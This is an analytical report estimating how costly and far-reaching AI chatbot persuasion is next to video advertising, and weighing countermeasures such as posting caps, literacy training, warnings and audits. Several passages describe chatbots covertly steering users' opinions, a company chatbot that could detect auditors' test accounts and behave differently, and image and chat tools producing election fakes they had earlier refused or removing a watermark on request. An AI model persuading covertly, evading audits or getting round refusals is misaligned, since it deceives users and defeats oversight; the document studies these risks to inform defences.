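If reaching people is the expensive part of persuasion, a risk estimate needs to include that cost. In a 2025 study, published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* in 2026, Chen and colleagues estimated that a campaign would pay $48 to $74 per voter persuaded with a chatbot and about $100 per voter persuaded with video advertisements. Which method is cheaper depends on how much of an advertisement's effect carries over outside a survey, and under most plausible assumptions video advertisements are cheaper.

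### How the estimate works

Chen and colleagues began with two survey experiments on 10,417 people. In December 2024, some participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher whose undocumented students could not afford college. Others talked to a chatbot that argued for letting undocumented students pay in-state tuition. The effects of the video and the chatbot were within 0.02 points of each other on a five-point index of support, both immediately and five weeks later. It made no detectable difference whether the chatbot introduced itself as an AI or as Nicole, a teacher in El Paso.

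The second experiment, in March 2025, used a newer model and real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbot was better than the advertisements at turning people against a $15 minimum wage (12.5 versus 9.7 percentage points) but worse on transgender people's use of restrooms (6.0 versus 9.8). The two were nearly equal on in-state tuition, and overall they differed by 0.1 points.

Since the two methods were about equally persuasive, Chen and colleagues gave them the same starting effect of 5 points, roughly what remained of the shift on tuition after five weeks. (Their supplementary table puts it nearer 7. Using 7 would cut every cost below by more than a quarter without changing how chatbots compare with advertisements.)

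Chen and colleagues then discounted the advertisement's effect, because people in a survey have to watch a video that people at home barely look at. The median expert they polled guessed that 14% of the effect would carry over, but they used the lowest answer, 1%, because real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. One percent of 5 points is 0.05 points, or one voter for every 2,000 views. Practitioners said that views cost about $50 per thousand in the 2024 election, so 2,000 views cost about $100.

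For the chatbot they kept the full 5 points, so that 20 conversations would persuade one voter. The price of a conversation came from three recruitment methods:

- An advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered no payment cost $199.74 and reached 14,523 accounts. It brought 650 clicks but only 55 conversations in which the user said anything. With about 5 cents for running the model, each conversation cost $3.68, and 20 cost $74.
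- An advertisement that offered a dollar for talking to the chatbot cost $264.35 including the payments, and produced 102 conversations. Each cost $2.64, and 20 cost $53.
- On Prolific, the paid survey site, a conversation cost $2.39, and 20 cost $48.

Even among the paid conversations, the user said nothing in 59%. Counting only the 73 conversations in which the user said at least two things raises the cost from $53 to $73 per voter.

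Few people would have these conversations, whatever they cost. The paid advertisement reached 8,253 people and led to 73 conversations. At that rate, showing it to 130 million people, about half of American adults, would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough to produce 5,500 persuaded voters. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and would persuade 21,000 of them even at 1% of the survey effect. Chen and colleagues therefore concluded that chatbots did not pose a substantially greater threat than existing campaign methods, although chatbots appeared to be cheaper.

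### The same discount for both

Chatbots appear cheaper only because Chen and colleagues cut the advertisement's effect to 1% and left the chatbot's at 100%. They call the calculation a bounding exercise and acknowledge that 100% may be too high. The table applies the experts' median of 14% to both, which reduces the 5-point effect to 0.7 points.

| | Cost of one exposure | Original cost per voter | 14% for both | 14% for both, chatbot effect raised by half |
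|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement | $0.05 | $100 | $7 | $7 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | $341 | $228 |
| Chatbot, paid Meta advertisement | $2.64 | $53 | $377 | $251 |
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta advertisement | $3.68 | $74 | $526 | $350 |

The choice of 14% matters less than the decision to apply the same discount to chatbots and video advertisements. With any shared discount, persuading a voter by chatbot costs 48 to 74 times as much as by video, because a conversation costs that many times more than a view. If 1% is right for both, video advertisements cost $100 per persuaded voter and chatbots cost $4,800 to $7,400.

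Applying 14% to chatbots is an assumption. The experts answered a question about YouTube videos, and someone typing replies to a chatbot is more attentive than someone waiting for a video to end. On Prolific, a campaign would be buying the same conditions as the survey, so there may be no reason to discount the chatbot's effect at all. But even if the chatbot keeps 100% of its survey effect, the advertisement is cheaper unless it keeps less than about 2% of its own. At 14%, the advertisement costs $7 per voter and the chatbot costs $48. Those figures use a price of $50 per thousand views, but in Google's data the price is $2.70 to $8.10. At those prices the advertisement is cheaper even if it keeps only 1% of its effect, with a cost of $5 to $16 per voter.

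Field evidence on chatbots suggests that survey estimates of their effects should be reduced somewhat. The open conversation about basic income that Velez and colleagues tested had only 44% to 64% as much effect on registered voters as on Prolific participants. Applying those percentages to the original figures gives about $75 to $170 per voter. Those voters were still taking a paid survey, so the effect outside a survey is probably smaller still. The stealth chatbot had 9% of the open conversation's effect, or 19% among people who received an argument. Those percentages fall on either side of 14%, but they reflect a weaker message as well as a more natural setting.

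The experts also estimated the effect one day after viewing, whereas the 5 points are the effect that remained after five weeks. Some of the fading may therefore be counted twice. Removing the double counting would lower the cost of both methods, but it would change their ranking only if one method's effect fades faster.

Newer models are more persuasive. In the later study by Chen and colleagues, chatbots shifted support for in-state tuition by 20.3 points and a campaign video shifted it by 13.5, so the chatbots were about 1.5 times as persuasive. Adjusting for that difference lowers the chatbot's cost per person persuaded to between $228 and $350, still more than 30 times the advertisement's $7. On the minimum wage, the chatbots were 2.3 times as persuasive as the video, which would lower the cost to about $150 to $230. At these recruitment prices, matching the cost per person persuaded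 of a video that persuades 13.5 people in a hundred would require a chatbot to persuade more than 600 in a hundred, which is impossible.

This arithmetic applies to a campaign that has to recruit its listeners. A company that owns a popular chatbot already has them, and its only direct cost is running the model. At 5 cents a conversation and 14% of the effect, it would pay about $7 per voter, the same as for an advertisement. But users seldom raise politics, so the company would have difficulty getting these conversations to happen. A campaign that copied the eight-week experiment would pay each participant up to $32 for a shift of about 1 point, or roughly $3,200 per voter, before any recruitment costs. A company whose users come unpaid would avoid almost all of that cost, though it would risk losing users who noticed the attempt to persuade them.

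### Why exposure varies more than persuasiveness

The cost study shows a general pattern that Tappin (2025) describes in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*. A message's total effect is the number of people who see it multiplied by its average effect on each person. Tappin argues that audience size varies far more in practice than the average effect does. Popular content often has tens or hundreds of times the audience of ordinary content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely ten times as persuasive as an average one.

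Suppose an ordinary message reaches 10,000 people and persuades 1% of them, or 100 people. If it were three times as persuasive, it would persuade 300. If the original message reached a hundred times as many people, it would persuade 10,000. Audience size also varied more than persuasiveness in the cost study. The chatbot's effect ranged from 6 to 20 points across three issues, a factor of about three, while the potential audience ranged from 110,000 people on Prolific to 42 million on YouTube, a factor of almost 400.

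Widely seen content may be less persuasive per view. Tucker (2012), in *Ad Virality and Ad Persuasiveness*, used field tests in which people were randomly shown either a product's video advertisement or an unrelated one of similar length, then asked whether they intended to buy the product. Advertisements with more views raised that intention less. The qualities that make people share a video may not make them want the product. If the same is true of political content, multiplying a viral post's views by an average effect overstates its impact. But persuasiveness per view would have to fall a hundredfold to cancel a hundredfold difference in views.

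Another problem is that Tappin compares messages with each other, while a risk estimate has to predict what AI will change. If AI makes every campaign's messages 50% more persuasive, total persuasion rises by 50%, even if audience size still explains most of the difference between one message and the next. Propagandists also can't simply choose to have 42 million viewers; they have to pay for them or get lucky. Tappin's argument is a good reason to doubt forecasts based only on persuasiveness tests, but it doesn't show that persuasiveness is harmless.

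An "exposure" to a chatbot can also last much longer than one to an advertisement. Hackenburg and colleagues report that conversations in which AI beat expert humans lasted a median of 14 minutes. They also cite Tappin's argument against overreading their results. In a later essay, *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026), Tappin suggests that the people willing to have a long political conversation with a persuasive AI may be a fraction of those who will sit through a 15- or 30-second advertisement.

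Tappin's later essay makes a correction that most estimates leave out, which is to account for what the same people would have encountered without the chatbot. If a campaign uses a chatbot in place of a video, the chatbot adds 6.8 points on in-state tuition, the difference between its 20.3-point effect and the video's 13.5. The video would have produced the other two-thirds of the effect. If the campaign would not otherwise have contacted those people, the whole 20.3 points count.

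### Estimates for the whole population

Several terms in the basic formula (people, share reached, average effect, share that lasts) now have measured values. The table covers 260 million American adults in a worst case for election advice, where every chatbot argues for the same side of one issue. It starts from the 20.3-point effect and adds one correction at a time. About 8% of adults use chatbots for election information, according to Pew, and about half use chatbots at all. About 38% of the effect on tuition remained after five weeks.

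| Assumption | People who could be moved | Effect on each (points) | People moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every adult has a persuasive conversation | 260 million | 20.3 | 53 million |
| Only the 8% who ask about elections do | 21 million | 20.3 | 4.2 million |
| Count only what lasts five weeks | 21 million | 7.7 | 1.6 million |
| Apply the 14% discount as well | 21 million | 1.1 | 225,000 |
| Three-quarters of those users have already decided | 5 million | 1.1 | 56,000 |

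Three corrections reduce the estimate from 53 million to 225,000. The least certain is the 14% figure, without which the estimate would be 1.6 million. With it, the effect is 1.1 points per user, close to the 1 point that Velez and colleagues found for the stealth chatbot on a yes-or-no vote. This is mild support at best, because their estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero.

The last row shows the effect of concentration when the people reached have made up their minds. The three-quarters figure is hypothetical, but heavy consumers of political content are usually committed partisans. If four of every five views of an advertisement go to people who already agree, the cost per voter rises from $7 to about $36. With the same share, the chatbot's cost per voter rises from $340–530 to about $1,700–2,600. The true increases would be smaller, because the survey experiments also included people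 who already agreed, so the 5 points reflect some of this. A chatbot's audience may be more lopsided than an advertisement's, since people start political conversations with a chatbot only if they want to.

Counting everyone who saw a false story also overstates how many people it could have misled. *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform* combined surveys with Twitter data to estimate how many people both saw and were likely to believe each of 139 viral news articles. False stories reached people with a wide range of political views, but those likely to believe them had more extreme views. Even the people likely to believe a story may have already held the same opinion, in which case it didn't change their minds.

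If AI instead reaches uncommitted people, it gains more supporters per person reached. In the 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot's effect on support for in-state tuition was 16.9 points among initial opponents and 20.3 among everyone. People who already supported the policy had little room to add to the count, so those in the middle probably moved furthest. A neutral person becomes a supporter by moving one step on the scale, while a strong opponent has to move three. Results for the minimum wage followed the same pattern, but those for transgender rights showed the reverse. In the eight-week experiment, the stealth effect did not depend on how strongly people felt at the start.

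Suppose half of American adults asked chatbots about elections, and most were uncommitted enough to double the effect to about 2.2 points. The chatbots would move 2.8 million people, a little over 1% of adults and enough to decide a close national election. Reach contributes more than persuasiveness to the increase from 225,000, since it rises about sixfold while the effect doubles. Nyhan and colleagues think this scenario is unlikely because they expect most people to keep consuming relatively little political news even when AI is everywhere. The scenario would also require rival companies to push the same side, because the effects of two equally popular chatbots pushing in opposite directions would mostly cancel out on average.

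### Estimating tail harm

These figures are of little help in estimating tail harm. The useful calculation for that is the number of heavily exposed people multiplied by the *added* chance that exposure leads one of them to do or suffer something serious. The number of people is roughly known. In the 2020 YouTube study, 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. That share of adults nationally would be about 1.6 million people, but the projection is based on about seven participants and could be several times too low.

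The estimate depends almost entirely on how much heavy exposure raises a person's chance of committing a violent act, which is unknown. If it adds one chance in a million per year, 1.6 million heavily exposed people would commit one or two extra violent acts a year. If it adds one in 10,000, they would commit 160. An opinion poll would not detect either increase, though 160 extra attacks a year would be a national emergency.

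Experiments are unlikely to settle whether heavy exposure raises the risk of violence. If it doubled the yearly risk from one in 100,000 to two in 100,000, researchers would need about 2.4 million people in each of two groups to detect the difference by the usual statistical standards, or three times the projected number of heavy consumers. They also could not ethically show people extremist videos for a year. Baum and colleagues judged that a test of repeated exposure would need an unrealistic number of people. They expected effects within subgroups to be even harder to detect, and heavy consumers are a very small subgroup.

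The evidence linking misinformation to violence is mostly correlations and case histories, such as that of the Capitol riot. Neither separates the effect of the content from people's existing loyalties and hostilities. The large experiments that reduced people's exposure to untrustworthy sources found no effect on average attitudes, but they were not designed to detect an effect as rare as one attack per million users.

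Harassment would take even fewer people. If one in a thousand of the 1.6 million sent a single threat to the same election official, that official would receive 1,600 threats. Harassment may not even require an audience, because one operator with a set of AI accounts could send as many. How often heavy exposure leads people to harass others is unknown. Harassers probably also seek out content about their targets, so exposure and harassment would be correlated even if exposure had no effect.

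Health behavior is easier to study because refusing a vaccine is common and leaves a record. It is also the area where the total effect on heavy consumers could rival the effect on the wider public. In the research on vaccine-skeptical content that Budak and colleagues cite, the heaviest consumers were just under 1% of people, and 1% of American adults is 2.6 million. Allen, Watts and Rand's estimate for Facebook comes to about 400,000 lost vaccinations after the 14% discount. Heavy consumers would match that figure if exposure had kept about one in six of them from getting vaccinated. But many of them presumably opposed vaccines before they found the content, so it had no added effect on them. Separating them from the people whom the content dissuaded requires records of what each person thought before exposure, as well as who refused a vaccine.

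Chatbots can cause rare but severe harm without spreading false news. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025) ("iatrogenic" means caused by treatment) collects incidents in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or fed psychosis, and warns that software designed to keep people engaged often validates what vulnerable users already think. These incidents show that the harm can happen, but not how often chatbots cause it. If one person in 10,000 has a psychotic episode in a given year for other reasons, about 13,000 of the 130 million American adults who use chatbots would have one, and some of their conversations would make the chatbot look responsible.

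There is experimental evidence that agreeable chatbots harden people's views. Tappin's later essay discusses a study in *Science* in which chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. People who discussed a real quarrel with a flattering chatbot were more convinced they were right and less willing to apologize than those who used a less agreeable one. Someone who believes a conspiracy theory might likewise become surer of it after asking such a chatbot about it. But the human responses came largely from strangers on Reddit and advice columnists, and a friend or spouse might flatter the user just as much. One of the less agreeable chatbots was also told to treat the user as being in the wrong.

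For the heaviest consumers of misinformation, too, a chatbot's effect depends on what it replaces. It might help someone who would otherwise spend the evening in a forum of fellow believers, especially since chatbots instructed to give evidence have weakened conspiracy beliefs for at least two months. But it might harm someone who would otherwise have talked to a skeptical brother. No one has measured which kind of conversation chatbots usually replace for these people, so it is uncertain whether AI raises or lowers tail harm.

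## Where measures against AI misuse should be aimed

A countermeasure can reduce either the number of people a message reaches or its effect on each of them. Reach varies far more than effect, which favors measures aimed at distribution, but the best target also depends on the harm. Showing less fake news to people who see it every day will change few votes, because most of them have already taken a side. It could still prevent violence or harassment if heavy exposure contributes to either.

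### The heaviest sharers

A few people, called supersharers, post most of the links to fake news sources, so a rule aimed at them would leave almost everyone else alone. Grinberg and colleagues simulated a cap of 20 political links a day per account on their 2016 Twitter data. The cap removed 32% of the content from fake news sources and affected only 1% of the content posted by people other than supersharers. They also suggested that platforms could rank frequent posters lower, or give priority to people who had not yet posted that day.

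The typical supersharer would rarely hit that cap, since the median one posted 7.6 political links a day in 2016 and the average one posted 15.9 in 2020. Most of the 32% must therefore come from a few extreme accounts or unusually busy days. The cap would also reduce sharing of real news, since the average supersharer in 2020 posted nearly five links to other political news sites for every link to a fake one. People who hit the cap could keep the fake links and drop the rest.

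Baribi-Bartov and colleagues propose limits on retweeting, which accounted for three-quarters of the average supersharer's posts. They suspect that many supersharers escaped Twitter's purges of fake accounts because they did not use automation, so better bot detection would probably miss them too. They do not know whether a limit would change supersharers' motivation, and supersharers could copy and paste posts instead.

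Baribi-Bartov and colleagues expect measures aimed at supersharers to remove a large portion of exposure to fake news, but their own data suggest a smaller gain. Only 5.2% of the panel followed a supersharer, and supersharers supplied about a quarter of the fake news available to those followers. If everyone's feed held the same amount of political news, silencing every supersharer in the panel would cut the fake news available to the panel by about 3%. If followers' feeds held ten times as much as other people's, the cut would be about 15%. The true gain could be larger, because these figures omit supersharers whom the researchers never matched to voter records.

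The best real-world evidence comes from January 2021, when Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts, and Donald Trump's, after the attack on the Capitol. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 500,000 American users. Misinformation fell among the removed users and among people who had followed them and stayed. The number of heaviest sharers in the panel fell from about 600 to less than half that after the removals, according to *Banning misinformation tweeters improved online discourse* (Danelski, 2024). The number of people sharing QAnon conspiracy theories fell from about 650 to 200 within two weeks, partly because many left on their own.

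McCabe and colleagues could not say how much of the decline the removals caused. The attack and the news coverage may also have led people to share less. Some of the sharing probably moved elsewhere. The researcher Manoel Ribeiro told Miller and Hendrix (2024), in *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol*, that banned users consistently migrate to platforms such as Telegram and Gab.

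Twitter could have removed more misinformation with about the same number of bans. The 1,361 panel members it removed after the January 6 riots, about 0.2% of the panel, had posted 24% of the panel's misinformation, according to Scimex's *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation*. In Baribi-Bartov and colleagues' data, the 0.3% of people who shared the most misinformation, called supersharers, had posted 80% of it. Twitter's choice looks better if the aim was to reduce reach. More than a quarter of the remaining panel members had followed at least one removed account, compared with the 5.2% of people who followed a supersharer, though some gap is expected because Twitter removed 70,000 accounts and there were only 2,107 supersharers.

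These limits would do little against one operator with many AI-run accounts. A thousand accounts posting 20 links each would produce 20,000 links a day without breaking the rule. Caps suit human supersharers, but to counter a swarm, platforms need to detect that one operator controls the accounts.

### Older people and heavy consumers

Training is supposed to help people reject false stories that reach them. *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience* (Moore and Hancock, 2022) evaluated MediaWise for Seniors, a one-hour online course that taught skills such as opening new browser tabs to see what other sources say about a claim. The 143 people who took it judged 64% of headlines correctly before the course and 85% after, while a comparison group went from 55% to 57%. Most of the gain came from true headlines, where accuracy rose from 52% to 88%, compared with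 a rise from 75% to 82% on false ones.

The researchers did not randomly assign people to the course. Those who took it had signed up through MediaWise, while the comparison group came from a survey company and started nine points lower. People who volunteer for an hour of training are probably keener to learn than typical older Facebook users, and much keener than committed readers of fake news sites.

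Randomized evidence gives little reason to aim training in spotting false news at older people in particular. Lyons, Montgomery and Reifler (2024), in *Partisanship and older Americans’ engagement with dubious political news*, analyzed a survey in which half the participants received ten short tips. The tips improved people's judgment overall but helped older people no more than younger ones. A meta-analysis of 31 studies, *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, found that older adults were already better than younger adults at telling true news from false. If older people share more false news because of partisanship, such training teaches a skill many of them already have. Lyons, Montgomery and Reifler suggest borrowing methods from research on reducing hostility between parties.

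Short videos reach far more people than courses. Before the European elections of June 2024, Google and its partners showed more than 120 million YouTube users videos about common manipulation techniques, such as blaming a single group for a complex problem. Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues later tested the videos on 19,735 people aged 45 and over (*Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, 2026). Viewers became better at recognizing the techniques and made better decisions about what to share. The gains, measured right after the video, were small, between 0.08 and 0.38 standard deviations. Some of the researchers worked for Jigsaw, the Google unit that helped make the videos.

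Google's own surveys of YouTube users found an average improvement of 1.5%. Biddlestone and colleagues equate that with about 9% in a laboratory, so only a sixth of the effect carries over to ordinary viewing. Campaign experts guessed that a similar share, 14%, carries over for persuasive advertisements. Any discount applied to AI persuasion should therefore also apply to the measures against it. Even so, 1.5% of 120 million is 1.8 million people, far more than any course has taught.

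Another option is to limit how often people see a message. Repetition sways older people most, especially when the news is false, and *Older Americans are more vulnerable to prior exposure effects in news evaluation* discusses what this implies for rules on political advertising targeted at them. A limit on how many times an advertiser could show one person the same ad would restrict the advertiser without requiring anything of the viewer.

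### Why general campaigns can backfire

Teaching everyone to be suspicious can make them doubt accurate news. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news stories about misinformation in experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. In the United States and Poland, almost all of these lowered belief in true claims as well as false ones. Gentler versions designed to avoid this, such as tips about spotting bias instead of fakes, did no better. In Hong Kong the effects were mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

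The harm from making people more skeptical of news depends on how much of their news is false. Moore and Hancock cite an estimate that about 99% of the news in people's diets is not false. If a campaign makes people 5 points less likely to believe any story, then for every hundred stories a typical person reads, it prevents 0.05 false beliefs and about 5 true ones. A false belief would have to do more than 99 times as much harm as a missed truth for the campaign to do more good than harm. For someone who gets a third of their stories from fabricators, the figure is 2. The same campaign could therefore harm most people and help the heaviest consumers of false news, which is a strong reason to aim it at that group.

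When Hoes and colleagues surveyed the American participants a week later, both the benefit and the added skepticism had disappeared.

Some lessons about misinformation don't make people doubt true claims. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, taught people the persuasion tactics most common in 214,646 fact-checked claims and reminded them that a persuasive tactic does not make a claim false. Among 749 American adults, average belief in true claims was almost identical in every group (5.08 to 5.09 on a seven-point scale). Overall, the lesson's effect on people's ability to tell true claims from false ones was too small to distinguish from chance, but on unfamiliar claims it widened the gap between their ratings of the two by 0.42 points.

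That result matters for AI misuse because a language model wrote all the false claims in the experiment, and new AI-written stories are often unfamiliar. The briefing also helped language models much more than people. It widened the gap for GPT-4o-mini from 0.77 points to 2.06, so platforms might gain more by giving it to the models that screen posts than to users. One of the two models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, needed the reminder. Without it, the model became less likely to accept true claims and no better at rejecting false ones.

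### Advertisers, editors and feeds

The Integrity Institute's *Don't Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks*, written during the 2024 American campaign, argues that AI-made falsehoods do little harm until somebody distributes them. It asks social media companies to adopt changes they already know will work and to rehire the election specialists they had laid off. The institute's members have done this work themselves, so they have an interest in the rehiring, but the research on reach supports the general argument.

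For paid advertising, the obvious measure is to label ads that use AI, which most of the AI-made campaign videos in the 2026 midterms did not do. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels make people think content is less accurate but have limited effects beyond that. Earlier experiments found the same drop when the labeled and unlabeled texts were identical. Labels can therefore make people doubt true content, and people may also trust unlabeled falsehoods more because they assume a person wrote them.

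A "made with AI" notice would appear on both a stock shot of a handshake and a fabricated speech by an opponent. A notice that the scene never happened would be more useful because it gives viewers information about accuracy. It would also cover fakes made without AI. But campaigns would have a reason to dispute which scenes qualify, and someone would have to settle those disputes in the last weeks of a race. No experiment has tested such notices on the 2026 ads.

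News outlets can check each new contributor's identity with a video call or by asking for references, which might have stopped much of the Iranian operation that used invented journalists. But small outlets have few staff to do this, and the checks would make it harder for unknown writers, and for dissidents who need a false name, to publish. They also wouldn't work on open sections where anyone can post.

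Editors could probably do more good with their headlines. Most people browsing social media read only the headline, and the vaccine stories estimated to have done the most damage on Facebook were ones that fact-checkers had not flagged. In a headline about a doctor's death, for example, an editor could state that the cause was unknown. This is easy to do but may reduce clicks, and a government that required it would be making editorial decisions for the press.

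Platforms can also change what their feeds amplify. Li and Gao's simulation suggests that X could narrow the gap in exposure between low- and high-credibility links without reducing engagement. But in *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Olivier Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues reduced people's exposure to sources that repeatedly publish misinformation by about 70% and found no measurable effect on the outcomes they had specified in advance. Feed changes are easier to justify as protection for the people most exposed to misinformation than as a way to change an election.

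### AI developers

Developers can train models to refuse requests, ban accounts, publish what they find and let outsiders test their products. Refusals work well for text about familiar election myths and badly for images. In the Brennan Center's tests, which Ahmed describes, a tool from the video company Runway produced a scene of someone tampering with mail but replaced the ballots with ordinary letters. The testers then gave the picture to Gemini, which put the ballots back. In October, Meta AI generated a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to produce in April. OpenAI did fix a discrepancy between two versions of ChatGPT, one of which had removed a "fictional" watermark on request.

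Anyone refused by one AI tool can try another, so one company's strict rules do little to prevent misuse on their own. Propagandists can also download free models and train them to persuade. A rule against all persuasion would also block the chatbots that have weakened belief in conspiracy theories.

OpenAI's bans on accounts used in AI-assisted influence operations have probably prevented little persuasion, because most of the banned operations had tiny audiences. The company's threat reports are more useful because they can alert editors and platforms to operations that reach people through outlets or accounts with existing audiences. They are also among the few sources that describe how many people an AI-assisted operation reached.

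AI developers differ on whether persuasion is one of the most serious dangers they test for. They often revise their policies, so each description here applies to the version whose date is given.

- OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It said it would handle the problem through rules for its models' behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.
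- Google DeepMind did the opposite in September 2025. It added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which covers models that could systematically change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings.
- Anthropic has dealt with persuasion mainly through its usage policy and not through the risk thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Since September 2025 the usage policy has allowed more ordinary political writing while prohibiting deception that disrupts democratic processes and the targeting of voters.
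- The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among four systemic risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. All three companies signed it.

Testing how persuasive a model is would catch a sudden jump in ability, which is a good reason to do it. But the test would reveal little about how many people the model will persuade, and opinion tests are poor predictors of whether people will act. Monitoring how people use a model gives a better idea of how many people it reaches. OpenAI's choice to rely on monitoring is therefore easier to defend than it may look, provided that the monitoring is thorough and outsiders can check it.

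Outside audits matter most when the company itself might be the persuader. Velez and colleagues argue that a company would have to persuade openly to have a meaningful effect, and that open persuasion is easier to regulate. Auditors could also catch stealthy persuasion cheaply. In the eight-week experiment, the chatbot argued its side in about 11% of openings by one measure. If an ordinary chatbot did so in a hypothetical 1%, auditors could usually detect the difference with about 90 conversations per chatbot. Testing 200 topics would take 36,000 conversations, or about $1,800 at 5 cents each, plus repeat tests for the ten or so topics that would raise a false alarm.

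The auditors would have to pose as users with different opinions. The experimental chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, so its answers averaged over all users might have shown little slant. A company could also recognize test accounts and treat them differently, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests, so the auditors' conversations would have to look like ordinary use.

### People who use chatbots

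The most promising measure aimed at users is a short warning. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Reed Orchinik and David Rand ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants first read a few sentences explaining that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate and can be instructed to persuade or to present one side. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that tried to change their view. In one experiment GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy, and in the other Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political questions.

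The warning cut the change in opinion by 48% (uncertainty range 37% to 60%), or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. A longer version that also revealed which side the chatbot would argue for worked no better. Trust in generative AI as a whole fell by less than a point, which is indistinguishable from no change.

A warning like this would be easy to show whenever a conversation turns to politics, which happens in about 6% of American conversations with Claude. In the worst case for the midterms, where all chatbots argue for the same side and together move 225,000 people, roughly halving the effect would protect about 108,000 of them. This estimate assumes that everybody reads the warning and that it works as well at home as in a paid survey.

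The warning's effect may not last in everyday use. Participants saw the warning just before the conversation and gave their opinions just after it. The effect of a notice that users dismiss when they sign up could wear off, as the effect of the lessons tested by Hoes and colleagues did within a week. Orchinik and Rand also note that a warning might work differently for factual beliefs, such as conspiracy theories, and that nobody has tested whether it weakens helpful persuasion. If it does, a warning on every conversation would make chatbots worse at correcting falsehoods.

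A company that wanted to manipulate its users would have no reason to display the warning. A law could require it, or schools and election offices could teach the same few sentences, though teaching them there would leave more time between the lesson and the conversation.

### Fairness, free speech and age

Rules against misinformation fall more heavily on Republicans in the United States. J.D. Vance attributed this to political bias by the platforms, Reason reported in 2024. Users' own sharing could also explain it, according to *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a study of 9,000 politically active Twitter users. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of those who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag and 4.5% of those who had shared a pro-Biden one (Mosleh, 2024, *Social media users’ actions, rather than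 biased policies, could drive differences*). The Trump group had also shared about four times as many links to low-quality news sites.

Mosleh and colleagues found that Trump supporters shared more links to low-quality sites, whether fact-checkers, politically balanced groups of ordinary people, or only Republicans rated the sites. A company that ignored party and punished people for sharing such links would therefore have suspended more Trump supporters.

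Mosleh and colleagues say they cannot rule out political bias in Twitter's suspensions. Accounts can lose access for many reasons, and the pro-Trump accounts were also more likely to be bots. The nine months they studied included the removals after the Capitol attack, which would have produced a partisan gap in suspensions on their own. The study shows that unequal suspensions are weak evidence of unfair rules.

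Community Notes on X provide a further check. A note counts as helpful only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, found that 70% of the posts with helpful notes came from Republicans and 30% from Democrats, though Democrats posted more overall. The notes also cover posts without links, which reduces the worry that link studies miss misinformation from the left. But they cover only posts that someone chose to correct.

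The gap also depends on which subjects a platform chooses to police. Republicans wrote 82% of the flagged posts about health and 64% of those about the economy. A platform that acted only on health would sanction about 4.5 Republican posts for each Democratic one, compared with 1.8 on the economy, even if it applied its rules fairly. Choosing which subjects to police is therefore a political decision that a neutral procedure cannot settle.

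Posting caps are easier to defend because nobody has to decide what is true. Anika Collier Navaroli, a former senior policy official at Twitter, told Miller and Hendrix that staff were governing worldwide political speech with "a few policies and a couple of people". Caps would still affect more Republicans than Democrats, but a person who reaches the limit can post again the next day, unlike someone whose account has been removed. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues defend limits on free-speech grounds, arguing that people who flood a debate crowd out everyone else. That argument better supports a cap chosen by a platform than one imposed by law, which would invite a First Amendment challenge in the United States.

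Age is a poor basis for any restriction. Most Americans over 65 visited no untrustworthy site around the 2020 election, so a rule for that age group would mostly affect people who had visited none. Voluntary training and limits on advertisers avoid this problem.

The table matches each route by which misinformation or AI persuasion reaches people with the measure most likely to affect it.

| Route of exposure | Measure | Evidence of effect | Main drawback |
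|---|---|---|---|
| Posts by supersharers | Posting caps and retweet limits | 32% less fake news content in a simulation | Also holds back real news |
| Sites that heavy consumers visit directly | Voluntary training | Gains among volunteers, who may be unlike heavy consumers | Few heavy consumers are likely to enroll |
| AI-written sites and fake accounts | Bans by developers and platforms | Accounts closed, but most had few readers | Operators can switch to open models |
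| AI images and video in feeds | Changes to ranking | Narrower exposure gap in a simulation | Little sign that average opinion changes |
| Paid advertising | Notices that a scene is invented; limits on repetition | Neither tested on AI-made campaign ads | Disputes over what counts as invented |
| Stories in legitimate outlets | Identity checks on new writers; careful headlines | Untested | Burden on small outlets and unknown writers |
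| Chatbot conversations about politics | Short warnings | Opinion change cut by 48% in experiments | May weaken accurate persuasion too |
| Hidden slant in a company's own chatbot | Outside audits | Should be cheap to detect, by the estimate above | Companies may recognize the tests |
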